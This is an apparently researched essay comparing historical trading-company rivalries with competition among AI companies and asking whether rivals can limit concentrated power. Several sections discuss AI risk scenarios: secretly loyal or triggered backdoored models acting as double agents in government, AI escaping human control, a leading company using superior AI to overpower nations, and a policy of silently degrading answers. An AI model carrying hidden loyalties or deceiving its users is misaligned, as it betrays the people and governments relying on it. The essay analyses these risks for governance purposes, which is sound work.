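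Oil producers managed to resist for a time. In 1872 they refused to supply a group of refiners, including Rockefeller, that had arranged special rates with the railways. The railways cancelled the contracts, but Rockefeller kept getting rebates, according to The Observatory's *The Oil War of 1872*, a chapter from Ida Tarbell's 1904 history.

Another of Tarbell's chapters, *The Price of Oil* (The Observatory), links high prices to periods when refiners combined and lower prices to the return of competition. But over the long run, prices fell. Kerosene, the lamp oil that was the refiners' main product, dropped from about 26 cents a gallon in 1870 to about 8 cents in 1885, helped by cheap crude oil and larger refineries. *Kerosene Is King* notes that falling prices left Standard Oil's opponents looking for a different argument to persuade households. Tarbell also describes how the company, despite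 being a near-monopoly, tried to raise prices in 1880 and learned that expensive oil weakened demand and encouraged competitors.

In 1911 the Supreme Court upheld an order that split Standard Oil into 34 companies for breaking the Sherman Act, an antitrust law passed 21 years earlier. By then, competition from new firms with Texan oil had only begun to weaken Standard Oil's hold on the industry, helping to reduce its share of refining to below two-thirds. The break-up left ownership as concentrated as before, because each shareholder received shares in all the new companies. Rockefeller became richer as their share prices rose, and the companies took years to start competing seriously with one another.

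### Why so many rivalries ended in merger

| Rivalry | Main competitors | Customers and suppliers | Other people | How it ended | Who ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch companies, 1595–1602 | Several, based in different cities | More spices reached Europe | Clashes in Java, with conquest only after the merger | Merger | The States General and the merchants |
| English East India companies, 1698–1709 | Two | Effect on prices unclear | Corruption in Parliament | Merger | The companies, with the Crown and Parliament |
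| British and French in India, 1740s–1761 | Two | Indian rulers had a choice of ally | Wars over Indian thrones | French defeat | British forces |
| Hudson's Bay and North West companies, to 1821 | Two | Trappers had a choice of buyer | 22 deaths at Seven Oaks | Merger | The companies, under government pressure |
| American railways and refiners, 1870s–1911 | Dozens at first | Lower prices, especially during price wars | Deaths in strikes and accidents | Pools and mergers, then regulation and a break-up | The companies, then Congress and the courts |

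All three rivalries between chartered companies of the same country ended in merger. The companies could earn more together because they would no longer have to outbid each other for goods or undercut each other's prices. Their governments also stood to gain, since the Dutch wanted help with a war, the English government wanted a loan, and British ministers in 1821 wanted order. No government could merge the British and French companies, whose owners and armies answered to different kings.

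There is good evidence that rivalry lowered prices in American grain freight, and reasonable evidence that it did so in oil. For the Dutch companies, the evidence is mainly that supply grew. In the fur trade, suppliers benefited instead, because they were paid more for what they sold.

Five cases are too few to establish a rule, and they are well known partly because they ended dramatically. Historians write less about quiet rivalries. The many small competitors that failed are also easy to overlook, although some of them fit the pattern. In 1617 James I chartered a Scottish East India Company, and the English East India Company and another chartered company paid its backers to give up their licence.

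Most of these companies also operated where law was weak or far away. The Dutch and British governments encouraged mergers that a modern competition authority would probably try to block. The American cases are closer to present conditions. The law eventually restrained those companies, but Standard Oil had dominated refining for more than 30 years before the courts broke it up.

### Rivalries that lasted

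The English and Dutch companies competed in the pepper trade for nearly two centuries. Pepper grew in too many places for either to control the supply. In the months after one early English voyage, the price of pepper in London fell from eight shillings a pound to little more than one, according to Financial History (2026). A sudden glut explains why the price fell so steeply, but pepper was still much cheaper in Europe in the later seventeenth century than in 1600.

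Nutmeg, by contrast, came almost entirely from the Banda Islands. The people of one island, Run, accepted English protection against the Dutch in 1616, but the small English garrison could not prevent the Dutch conquest five years later. After that, the Dutch company could restrict supply and charge European customers far more than it paid. Competition between the two companies, which had held down the price of the other spice, did not protect the growers or buyers of nutmeg.

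Bengal before 1757 is a better example of rivalry that restrained companies. Dutch, English, French and Asian merchants all bought cloth there, and the historian Om Prakash has argued that weavers could bargain because they could take their work to another buyer. The nawabs were also still strong enough to stop the companies from easily using force against the weavers or one another. Alivardi Khan, who ruled from 1740 to 1756, kept the British and French from fighting in Bengal even while they were at war further south. After the Battle of Plassey in 1757, the English company controlled the nawab, and its agents used that power to make weavers work for it at lower prices.

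The slave trade shows that competition, even when it lasts, may do little for people who are not party to the bargain. England's Royal African Company received a monopoly in 1672, but Parliament opened the trade in 1698 to other merchants who paid a duty, and dropped the duty in 1712. *Parting Companies* argues that this company lost its privileges while the East India Company kept its own because the two had different supporters within the empire and faced different political conditions in Africa and Asia. Planters in the Caribbean and North America, for instance, wanted more slaves at lower prices, and new traders were eager to supply them.

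The monopolist never recovered, and Parliament dissolved it in 1752. British ships carried about 270,000 captives from Africa from 1676 to 1700, and about 550,000 from 1726 to 1750. Growing demand for sugar would have increased the trade anyway, but open competition helped it expand faster.

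## How could several competing AI companies limit one another's power?

Rivalry among trading companies protected Bengal's weavers only while the nawabs could restrain those companies. Competing AI companies might restrain one another in several ways, but each would also work only under certain conditions.

### Power against power

James Madison, one of the framers of the American constitution, gave the idea its best-known form in *Federalist 51*, published in February 1788. To prevent any branch of government from gradually absorbing the powers of the others, he wanted to give the officials in each branch the legal means and a personal motive to resist the other branches. "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition," he wrote. He added that the means of defence must match the danger of attack, and that no branch should depend on another for its pay.

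AI companies have a motive to resist one another, because each wants the others' customers. However, they lack the legal means that Madison had in mind. A president can veto a bill and Congress can remove a president, but OpenAI can resist Google only by offering people an alternative, publicising what Google has done or going to court.

The economist John Kenneth Galbraith applied a similar idea to markets in his 1952 book *American Capitalism*. He thought that when a few firms dominate an industry, strong buyers and suppliers restrain them more than competitors do, and he called this countervailing power. Sears, a large American retailer, bought so many tyres from Goodyear that it paid far less than the usual price. By this reasoning, the best check on an AI company might be a very large customer. But Sears could have bought its tyres elsewhere, so a strong buyer still benefits from competition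 among sellers. Galbraith warned that countervailing power weakens when demand exceeds supply, since a seller can then replace a difficult customer. AI companies that are short of compute may be able to do this now.

### Customers and staff who can leave

A company that treats its customers badly will lose them if they can easily switch to a comparable competitor. Switching gets harder as an AI system accumulates information about its user. A law firm that has spent two years teaching one company's assistant about its cases would have to start again with another. Stanger therefore wants users to be able to take this information with them, as they can take a phone number to a new network.

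*Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (Konwinski, 2026) describes a case in which users' objections led Anthropic to drop a policy. The policy could silently worsen its product's answers when a user seemed to be training a competing AI system, and researchers criticised it. Anthropic may have feared losing customers to competitors, but the criticism might have been enough even without competition. Konwinski was more troubled that the company had assumed the decision was its to make.

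Employees can also limit a company's power by threatening to leave for a competitor. In November 2023 OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to follow him to Microsoft. The threat was credible because Microsoft had offered them jobs, and Altman was reinstated within five days. But the employees defeated the board, whose job was to oversee Altman. Their ability to leave therefore restrains whoever they oppose, and can protect a leader they like from oversight.

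This check also weakens as AI takes over the staff's work. *The main impact from automated AI production concentration* adds that a highly automated firm may be easier for outsiders to seize.

### Exposing abuse and defending against it

Some abuses are too technical for customers to notice. One example is a secret loyalty, a hidden bias that makes an AI system favour its developer or some small group. Such a system might give slightly slanted advice to thousands of officials. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Hadshar and Davidson, argues that a single project could hide such loyalties more easily than if there were several projects, because fewer outsiders would have the expertise to find them. A competitor has experts who can look for them and a commercial reason to publish what those experts find.

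However, a competitor can only test the models it can access. A company may use its most capable model only internally, and then the evidence would have to come from employees or inspectors. Competition can also make abuse easier to hide. Hadshar and Davidson acknowledge that a chief executive in a close race may find it easier to justify skipping the internal checks that would reveal a secret loyalty.

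One company's AI might also help people defend themselves against another's. Owen Cotton-Barratt argues in *AI, centralization, and the One Ring* (2024) that people become harder to exploit if they can buy good AI services at competitive prices. A bank could use one company's model to find weaknesses in its software before an attacker found them with another's. Customers could also insist on strong evidence that a system had no secret loyalties. Cotton-Barratt hopes that other AI projects, and a public equipped with their AI, would punish any project that behaved badly.

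For this to work, defending must not be much harder than attacking. The bank can repair its software, but a good model may not help a city much against a new biological weapon if a vaccine takes months to make. The defender's AI must also be nearly as capable as the attacker's. One commenter on Cotton-Barratt's essay expected the first superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than any human, to beat everyone else as thoroughly as chess computers beat human champions. Another thought a small group of powerful projects was more likely. A third complained that nobody had restrained OpenAI when, in the commenter's view, it acted against its own charter. This is a fair objection to relying on others to punish a company, since its competitors may gain little by enforcing its promises.

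### Limits on prices and on leverage over governments

Competition limits what a company can charge. Suppose a hospital uses an AI service worth $40 million a year to it. A competitor offers a slightly worse service, worth $37 million, for $10 million, and switching would cost the hospital $2 million. The hospital would get a net benefit of $25 million from switching, so its current supplier can charge at most $15 million if it is to match that benefit. Without the competitor, the supplier could charge up to $40 million.

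The $15 million is the competitor's price plus the difference in quality and the cost of switching. The supplier can charge more if the quality difference or the switching cost grows. The same reasoning applies to conditions that a customer dislikes, such as a demand for its data. All this assumes that the companies set prices independently, unlike the American railways when they formed pools. Cotton-Barratt worries that a small number of AI projects could collude and act much like a single project.

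Having several suppliers also protects a government that relies on AI. Musk could affect the war in Ukraine because the country had no substitute for his satellites. A second supplier would have weakened his position, but only if Ukraine's forces had already bought and tested its equipment. Governments have to pay for a backup years before they need it, and it fails if all the suppliers refuse together. But a government that can easily replace a company can also ignore that company's refusal to do something wrong.

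### When more companies help and when they hurt

Suppose each of three AI companies independently has a 70% chance of refusing to take part in an abusive plan. Whether three companies are safer than one depends on how many of them the plan needs.

If there are three AI companies and each independently has a 30 per cent chance of agreeing to a request, the effect of competition depends on how many companies must agree. A president who wants to deny an opposition party any access to good AI needs all three, because the party could use any company that refused the president. The chance that all three agree is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7 per cent. A general who wants an AI system to help him plan a coup may need only one company. The chance that all three refuse him is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 34.3 per cent, so the chance that at least one agrees is 65.7 per cent. With a single company, the chance of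 agreement would be 30 per cent in both cases.

Real companies don't decide independently, because they may share suppliers and investors and face the same government. The last two columns of the table assume that half the time a shared influence leads every company to make the same choice. The chance that this choice is to agree is still 0.3.

| Number of companies | Plan needs all, independent | Plan needs any one, independent | Plan needs all, partly correlated | Plan needs any one, partly correlated |
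|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 9% | 51% | 19.5% | 40.5% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 65.7% | 16.4% | 47.9% |
| 5 | 0.2% | 83.2% | 15.1% | 56.6% |
| 10 | under 0.001% | 97.2% | 15.0% | 63.6% |

Correlation between the companies moves both results towards the single-company figure of 30 per cent. It especially weakens the protection against plans that need every company. The president's chance falls almost to zero as the number of independent companies grows, but it never falls below 15 per cent if the companies are partly correlated, because adding more does not reduce an influence that they all share.

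Many plans lie between the two extremes. If the general needed two of the three companies, perhaps because one alone had too little compute, he would succeed 21.6 per cent of the time, less often than with a single company.

The general's chance of success also depends on whether refusals become public. Suppose he approaches the companies one at a time, and each refusal has an even chance of becoming public and ending the plot. His chance of success with three companies falls from 65.7 to 44 per cent. If every refusal became public, it would fall to 30 per cent, the same as with one company, so even then having three companies would give no extra protection against this kind of plan.

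Each company's 0.7 probability of refusing may also change with the number of companies. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, points out that when one company gives up profits by not making a harmful product, another may make it instead. A company that expects this has less reason to refuse. If competition cut each company's probability of refusing to 0.5, a plan that needed any one of three companies would succeed 87.5 per cent of the time, and a plan that needed all three would succeed 12.5 per cent of the time. That 12.5 per cent would still be lower than with one company, but much higher than the 2.7 per cent when each company's probability of refusing is 0.7.

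### Hadshar and Davidson on a single project

Hadshar and Davidson ask what would happen if the United States merged all its projects to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. The government could also shut down every project except the leading one. They call the remaining project "western" but assume it would be American, because they expect AGI to arrive before any country other than the United States or China could build it.

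A single project would reduce racing among American companies, though perhaps not by much. Teams within it might still compete, and the government could instead reduce racing by regulating several companies. Competition can also encourage caution. Companies have a reason to examine one another's systems and to publish safety research that makes them look responsible. They may also build safer products if customers can tell which products are safer.

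The effect of a merged American project on the race with China is less clear. Combining the companies' compute might speed up American progress and lengthen the country's lead, which would give it more time to pause when AI becomes dangerous. But China might respond by merging its own projects, or try to slow the Americans down, for example by blockading Taiwan. Bureaucracy might also slow the American project. And if politicians had justified the project as a way to beat China, they would find it hard to support a pause.

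Hadshar and Davidson are also unsure whether centralising would improve security. Thieves would want a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that are needed to run a copy of it. A single project would have fewer systems to protect and more help from the government. But it would also attract more determined attacks, perhaps before its defences were ready, and if it grew large enough, it could have more people and buildings to protect than the separate companies did. They conclude that centralising would do more to protect the weights from less capable thieves than from China, which has both the skill and the strongest motive to steal them.

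They are more confident that a single project would concentrate power. It would hold more resources than any one of several companies and face fewer outside experts. It would have no competitor to force it to sell its best systems, so the rest of the world would have worse AI. It would probably also be closer to the government, because a president could give more attention to one project than to each of five.

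Designing the project well could offset some of this. The government might let many companies adapt the project's models and sell access to them, and it might forbid the project to lobby politicians or invest in the media. But these safeguards would depend on policy, and Hadshar and Davidson ask what would stop a very powerful project from ignoring them. By contrast, a company with competitors has to sell good products to survive, whatever its leaders want.

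This is the strongest part of Hadshar and Davidson's argument, but it depends on competitors staying close behind the leader. A company far in the lead could also stop selling its best systems. Hadshar and Davidson suggest requiring a leader to offer cheap access to models nearly as good as its best, or to sell competitors the weights of models trained with a tenth as much effective compute as its best. Protection against a dominant company would then depend on policy as well as competition.

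They conclude that centralising is probably harmful on balance because it concentrates power, but they call the overall effect very uncertain. They also think that how well either arrangement is run matters more than the number of projects. They say they could be wrong because, among other reasons, the government might fail to secure several companies or regulate the race between them, or China might not speed up in response.

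They also reject the claim that rising costs make a single project inevitable. They argue that two projects can survive if AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, since each could cover its costs with half the revenue. But they neglect their own point that competition lowers prices. Suppose a monopolist would earn $250 billion and training costs $100 billion per project. If competition cut total revenue to $180 billion, two equal projects would earn $90 billion each and both would lose money. For both to survive, the revenue a monopolist would earn has to exceed twice the training cost by a margin that depends on how hard the projects compete.

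### What their readers replied

John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, objected that Hadshar and Davidson had missed the most important consideration, that a single project would probably slow AI progress dramatically. They had treated bureaucracy as a drawback because it could cost the United States its lead. Someone who thinks safety research needs more time might welcome the delay. Davidson agreed that this was reasonable, but he didn't want a slowdown that also made the people managing the risks less competent.

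It is unclear from history how large the delay would be. Another reader mentioned the Manhattan Project, and Wentworth answered that almost nobody in the West had been working on a bomb before it, so the project created the effort rather than centralising an existing one. He preferred the example of nuclear fusion, where he thought progress slowed after one costly reactor design received most of the public funding. A third reader replied that fusion had lacked the materials it needed, and that its difficulty may have caused the centralisation.

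A related reply was that if several companies try different approaches, the best of them is likely to be better run than a single project picked in advance. This supports having several companies if the aim is fast progress, but not if the aim is to gain time.

The most damaging reply on security was that several companies are only as secure as the weakest, because a thief needs to rob only one. If each of three companies had a 10 per cent chance of losing its weights, and the thefts were independent, the chance of at least one loss would be about 27 per cent. A single project would be a more tempting target, but its risk would have to nearly triple to be as high. These figures are invented, and the comparison assumes that the companies' models would be about equally dangerous, but the example shows why government help with security matters so much to Hadshar and Davidson's case.

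Other readers questioned how much weight the two authors gave to concentrated power. One thought people could wait a few years for better AI services. Davidson answered that even a few years of very unequal access could have lasting effects. Another reader noted that their conclusion depends on their view that AI systems are unlikely to escape human control, a risk they put below 10 per cent. Someone who thought escape was likely would care more about how careful the first successful project was than about the number of projects.

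One reader opposed a centralised project in the near future because they expected President Trump to appoint a leader who would ignore the dangers. A single appointment would matter much more if there were only one project. Another reader thought the decision to centralise was so hard to influence that researchers should work on making either arrangement safer.

### One company with owners around the world

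Bostrom proposes that private companies develop AGI under government rules and sell shares widely, including to foreigners. He calls this open global investment and does not settle whether there should be one leading company or several. In June 2025 he thought existing arrangements already roughly resembled the version with several companies. Those arrangements moved closer to it in November 2026, when Anthropic first sold shares to the public.

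In the version with one company, a publicly traded "AGI Corp" would get subsidies and tax breaks, and the American government might restrict its competitors' access to advanced chips. AGI Corp could also buy those competitors, with the government agreeing not to enforce antitrust law. Foreign states could own shares, up to perhaps 20 per cent each. Bostrom hopes part-ownership would make rival states less desperate to win a race or to sabotage the company.

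Bostrom argues that this would spread influence more widely than a national project. The Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0, where everyone has the same amount, to 1, where one person has everything. Bostrom estimates that it is 0.90 to 0.92 for share ownership worldwide. He calculates that it would be 0.96 for an American project in which every American had an equal stake and nobody else had any, because Americans are only 4.2 per cent of the world's population.

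The comparison is a better measure of who has a financial stake than of who makes decisions. Bostrom's example has three classes of shares, with 1, 10 and 1,000 votes each, and founders can hold the 1,000-vote shares. A founder with one of these for every 999 one-vote shares held by others would outvote them by 1,000 to 999. Bostrom says the numbers are only illustrative and that votes should ideally be widely spread, but founders have good reasons to want them concentrated.

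Bostrom thinks whether to have one company or several depends on what kind of technology AGI is. If it resembles earlier general-purpose technologies, competition should bring faster progress and lower prices. If it could escape human control, the leading company may need to pause while its safety staff catch up, which is hard to do with competitors close behind. Either way, he wants companies and government to be able to block each other. With a single company, this check would depend on one relationship, and the government would have no other company to turn to if it broke down.

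One of his suggestions is for a group of countries to each hold a cryptographic key and regularly send a signed message to AGI Corp's data centres, which would shut down if too few messages arrived. The designers could set the threshold so that no country could stop the data centres alone but two-thirds of the countries together could. The mechanism would protect foreign investors if the United States tried to seize the company, provided that the American government did not disable it first.

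### An allied project

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) makes a case for a single project run by the United States with allied governments and private companies. His model is the F-35 fighter programme, in which Lockheed Martin is the main contractor and allies share the cost. The partners would begin with a pilot, build larger data centres if it worked, and eventually absorb the remaining private and national projects. By then, chip makers might sell their best chips only to the partnership.

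Belfield compares private, national and allied projects on seven properties. He ranks the allied project first for legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, avoiding harmful races and resisting misuse. He ranks it second to a national project for security and last for feasibility. These rankings are his own judgements, which he presents as a contribution to an open debate.

The partners in the project would check one another's power. Allies supply much of what it would need, including chips from Taiwan and chip-making machines from the Netherlands, so they could threaten to withdraw. A leader would also find it hard to plan a surprise attack if several governments had to know about each large training run. But Belfield expects the American government to make the final decisions after consulting the others, and he doubts that East Asian allies would defy a country that defends them against China,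 so their threat to withdraw might be weak.

His argument about cost has weakened since 2024. He thought that data centres costing hundreds of billions of dollars would be among the largest corporate investments ever, and that a trillion-dollar one would probably need a state's involvement. Amazon alone now invests about $220 billion a year, so companies may be able to fund larger data centres without governments than he expected.

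| Arrangement | Who makes the main decisions | What could stop them | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several companies | Each company, under government rules | Competitors, regulators and shareholders | A careful company may lose out to a careless one |
| One leading company | Its board and largest voting shareholders | The host government and other shareholders | Customers have nowhere else to go |
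| National project | One government | Its courts, legislature and voters | Other countries have no say |
| Allied project | Mainly the American government | Allies and companies that threaten to withdraw | Hard to set up, and allies may be unable to leave |

### Competition within a framework of rules

Some writers think that dividing power works only when rules hold the parts together. Cosmos Institute's *When Decentralization Fails* makes this argument against activists who want local communities to own and run small AI models. It argues that someone would still have to pay for the computers, set technical standards and settle disputes between communities, and that voluntary agreement gives nobody the authority to do so.

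The essay draws instead on Elinor Ostrom, a political economist who studied how people manage shared resources such as fisheries. She found that lasting arrangements often had several layers. Farmers around Valencia in Spain share irrigation water through local associations, and a tribunal that has met for at least five centuries settles their disputes. Similarly, a medical licensing body could refuse to certify doctors who relied on an unsafe AI tool, and insurers could charge those doctors more. An AI company would then have to satisfy many institutions, so capturing one regulator would not be enough.

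These institutions have their own interests. A reader of the essay pointed out that taxi drivers might call a technology unsafe because it threatened their jobs. The essay also concedes that checks on how people use AI cannot change the fact that a handful of companies build the most powerful models.

Konwinski doesn't consider a few secretive companies a truly competitive market. To address that problem, he wants public and philanthropic money to pay for a shared research centre with enough compute to work on the most advanced AI. He admits that the centre could not match the largest companies' budgets. It could still train independent experts who know how such systems work, and exposing abuse depends on those experts.

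Another suggestion is to let one organisation train the best models and many others sell them. *Distinguishing ways AI can be “concentrated”* separates concentration in developing AI, in providing it as a service and in controlling it. A reader objected that the three depend on one another, because whoever develops or provides the AI can cut off everyone else's access. Rules might prevent that, but someone would have to enforce them against the developer.

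Hadshar and Davidson suggest that companies should need a central body's approval before training a much more capable model. The body could stop a careless company from undermining the others' caution. But someone could also use it to control all the companies, so its own powers would need limits.

Other rules create less new authority, including the one Stanger wants for customers. Americans could not keep their mobile numbers when they changed networks until the Federal Communications Commission made the companies allow it in November 2003. The companies had spent years trying to delay the rule because it would make it easier for customers to leave.

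## Are the AI companies level and independent enough to hold one another back?

An AI company can expose a competitor's abuses, or help people defend themselves against the competitor's AI, only if its own systems are nearly as good. It must also be free to act, which is harder if both companies depend on the same suppliers and investors. In late 2026, the leading companies are close in capability but have many suppliers and investors in common.

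### How long a company stays ahead

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from more than 50 tests of AI systems into one score. OpenAI's GPT-4 had the highest score for 352 days after its release in March 2023, according to Epoch AI. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024 and was the first of 17 models to lead between then and June 2026. Those 17 models led for a median of about seven weeks, and none led for as long as 100 days.

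The lead passes between companies less often than between models. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days from September 2024, and its o1 led for the next 98, so OpenAI stayed ahead for more than six months. By June 2026 it led by only 0.3 points, with GPT-5.5 Pro at 161.3 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 161.0. The best models have gained about 15 points a year since April 2024, so 0.3 points is roughly a week's progress. The uncertainty in either score is much larger than 0.3 points.

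Rankings from November 2026 differ on which company is ahead. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all released flagship models between 9 and 18 November, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 passed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on an index run by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models. But on Arena, where people vote between two anonymous answers, Gemini 4 Carbon came first and Fable 5.2 seventh.

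Arena's top ten models came from Google, Meta and Anthropic and were within 26 points of one another, according to IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026). That gap means voters would prefer the first model to the tenth about 54 per cent of the time. But votes measure what people like, so they might not reflect a large difference in an ability such as finding security flaws.

In the spring of 2026, the economics newsletter Noahpinion described a less even contest in *What if a few AI companies end up with all the money*, with Anthropic and OpenAI dominating the industry and Meta and xAI apparently unable to keep up. Meta's Muse Wonder was fourth on Arena by November, so the judgement about Meta now looks premature. The newsletter's argument about security is stronger. A bank needs a model at least as good as its attackers' models, so it will pay for the best available, and that money helps the leaders stay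 ahead.

These rankings cover only models that outsiders can test. Anthropic delayed the wide release of its Mythos model in 2026 because it was so good at hacking. So a company could be well ahead internally even if the public scores looked level.

### Open-weight and Chinese models

Some developers publish their models' weights, so anyone with enough compute can run a copy and the developer cannot take the weights back. If a leading company refused to serve a government or a bank, that customer could use an open-weight model instead. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models were an average of four months behind the best closed ones between January and May 2026, up from an average of three months between January 2023 and October 2025.

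The four-month figure favours open-weight models. Epoch AI recalculated the scores many times with resampled test results, and counted an open-weight model as caught up with a closed one if it scored higher in at least 5 per cent of the recalculations. If the open-weight model must have the higher score outright, the gap is six months. The average difference of 8 points also equals about six months of progress at the recent rate. The true gap may be larger, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests and closed developers don't always release their best work.

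Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of 7 months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14, according to Epoch AI. Every model to lead Epoch's index in that time was American. Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, including Moonshot's Kimi and Z.ai's GLM. Anyone who wanted a substitute that no American company could withdraw might therefore have to trust how a Chinese developer trained it.

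### When a few months become a large lead

Cotra (2026) argues in *Could a company overpower nations?* that today's small leads could become decisive. She expects people to rely increasingly on AI for protection against other AI, for example to repair software, detect fraud or stop armed drones. That can work while several companies' systems are about equally good. But AI may speed up AI research so much that progress feeds on itself, which is called an intelligence explosion. The leading company would then make far more progress in each month of its lead, and other companies' AI might no longer offer any protection against it.

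Cotra describes two ways the leading company could use this position. It could sell its AI to the government, so that the police and the army came to depend on it. If the AI were secretly loyal to the company's chief executive, the government would in effect be full of double agents. Alternatively, the company could keep its best AI to itself and use it to design weapons that threatened even the American military.

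A rough calculation shows how much a lead could grow if AI progress sped up. Suppose capability, meaning something like the length of task an AI system can complete, doubles every four months. A company three months ahead is then 2^(3/4), or about 1.7, times as capable as its competitor. If progress runs ten times faster, three months contain 7.5 doublings instead of 0.75, and the same three-month lead makes the company 2^7.5, or about 180, times as capable.

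The table applies the same formula to the gaps that Epoch AI measured.

| Lead | Present pace | Three times faster | Ten times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven weeks (median time a model leads the index) | 1.3 | 2.3 | 16 |
| Three months | 1.7 | 4.8 | 181 |
| Four months (open-weight models) | 2 | 8 | 1,024 |
| Seven months (Chinese models) | 3.4 | 38 | about 185,000 |

The leader's advantage would take time to grow, so governments and competitors would have a few weeks to notice and respond. Suppose the leader's research speeds up tenfold when its AI reaches a certain level, and its competitor reaches the same level three months later. The leader would be 8 times as capable as its competitor after one month, 38 times after two and 181 times after three. The ratio would then stop growing because the competitor's research would speed up too.

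This calculation assumes that both companies follow the same path, that the follower learns nothing from the leader, and that the faster pace lasts. A system that can complete tasks 180 times as long also isn't necessarily 180 times as powerful. The gap looks less dramatic on Epoch AI's index, where a three-month lead is now about 4 points and would be about 37 if progress were ten times as fast. That is slightly more than the difference between the original GPT-4 and GPT-5.5 Pro, and few people would rely on GPT-4 to find flaws that GPT-5.5 Pro had hidden.

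### What could close the gap

In practice the follower would probably learn a good deal from the leader. Spies could steal the leader's weights, employees who changed jobs could bring ideas with them, and the follower could train its model on the answers the leader's model gives customers. Anthropic once had a policy, since abandoned, of silently worsening answers for users who seemed to be training a competing system, which suggests that it took this last risk seriously. If such leaks cut the lead from three months to one, the leader at the tenfold pace would be about 6 times as capable as the follower, instead of 180 times.

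A leader could make some of these leaks less useful. Competitors cannot train on the answers of a model that the company uses only internally. If AI systems did most of the research, fewer employees would understand it well enough to take it elsewhere. If the research also went ten times faster, someone who spent a month between jobs would miss as much progress as ten months used to bring. Stolen weights would be up to date when stolen, but the thief would need a lot of compute to use them.

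Research also depends on experiments, which need compute and time. Suppose experiments take up half of a research project's time and AI cannot shorten them. Even if AI did everything else instantly, the project would finish only twice as fast, and a three-month lead would be worth a factor of 2.8. To speed up research tenfold, AI would have to find ways of doing it with far fewer or much quicker experiments.

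Physical limits would also slow a company that tried to use its lead. A new American power plant typically waits about five years to connect to the grid (Akimitsu, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence: Supply-Chain Chokepoints and the Reach of Industrial Policy*). A company with an excellent design for a weapon would still need a factory, materials and people to build it, probably where a government could see the work. These limits offer less protection against hacking, because a company could use better hacking software immediately.

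### Has AI research begun to speed up?

Progress has accelerated, but by much less than tenfold. According to Epoch AI, the best models gained about 8 points a year on the index before April 2024 and have gained about 15 a year since. Growth in the length of task that AI can complete, as measured by METR, accelerated by 40 per cent from October 2024. Epoch AI notes that the change roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, and with more use of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. Human researchers introduced both methods, so the acceleration is weak evidence that AI had begun to speed up its own development.

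The index shows no further jump in early 2026. Between GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026, the top score rose by about 11 points in eight and a half months, or about 16 points a year. A tenfold acceleration would have meant about 150 points a year. But scores for released models lag behind research, since a company could speed up its work internally for months before the public saw the results.

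### Cotra's remedies

One response would be to keep several companies at the same level. Cotra thinks this would be difficult to arrange, and that a closer race would leave each company less time to make its AI safe. She is more interested in two rules. The first would require a company to sell any model it uses internally. The second would require companies to train their models to obey the law and not the company, with internal controls to stop a chief executive or anyone else from secretly changing that. A third party would have to check that companies followed both rules.

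The first rule would stop a leader from keeping its best AI to itself, but its effect would depend on the details. A company could set a price that few could afford, or say that it had no compute to spare. A one-month delay between internal use and sale would matter much more if research ran ten times faster. The rule would sometimes conflict with safety. Anthropic held Mythos back because of what hackers could do with it, and PYMNTS reports that OpenAI offers its GPT-6 Cyber model only to approved security customers. A workable rule might let inspectors and trusted defenders use such a model before everyone else.

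The second rule addresses the double agents, but inspectors would need to determine what a model was loyal to. A model that passed every test could still have a loyalty that appeared only in response to a particular instruction. The rule would also do little about a company that became dominant without breaking any law.

One of Cotra's readers suggested that governments could instead stop companies from building AI that matches human researchers. That would avoid the problem of growing leads, but it would need an agreement that every leading company, including the Chinese ones, had reason to keep.

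### Altman's three outcomes

Sam Altman has discussed the same danger with his staff at OpenAI. On 19 October 2026, the technology news site The Information cited people familiar with the internal meeting in reporting that he had described three ways the race might end. The other published accounts rely on its report.

In the first outcome Altman outlined, an international body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency audits the most powerful systems before release and monitors compute use. Several companies could keep competing under its supervision. According to The News International's *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals*, he appeared to favour this option.

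The second, the "Demis plan", is named after Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind. The main AI companies would merge, or work through a single organisation like CERN, the European physics laboratory, and supply models to participating countries. Altman named the third after Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI safety. In that plan, one company would build AI that improves itself, become overwhelmingly rich, and use its power to "melt everyone else's GPUs", the chips that train AI models.

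Accounts differ on what melting the chips would involve. Infobae's *Sam Altman advierte que la carrera por la IA podría terminar con* (2026) describes a company cutting off its competitors' access to chips. Correio do Estado's *Sam Altman alerta para um possível final "terrível" na evolução da inteligência* says the phrase need not mean physical destruction, while Inc. Russia mentions the extreme case of disabling other companies' computers altogether. Yudkowsky used a similar phrase in 2022, when he gave burning all GPUs as an example of a drastic act that might stop anyone from building dangerous AI, not as a way for one company to beat its competitors.

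Altman called the third outcome "terrible" and said he had included it for completeness. But he reportedly told staff that OpenAI must not fall behind its competitors, and the company planned to decide within a year which outcome to support. The leader of a company in a close race has a reason to describe another company's victory as a disaster. Still, his fear is consistent with Cotra's argument, and he considered it realistic enough to discuss with employees. Two of his three outcomes would end competition between the companies, one by agreement and the other by force.

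### Concentration along the supply chain

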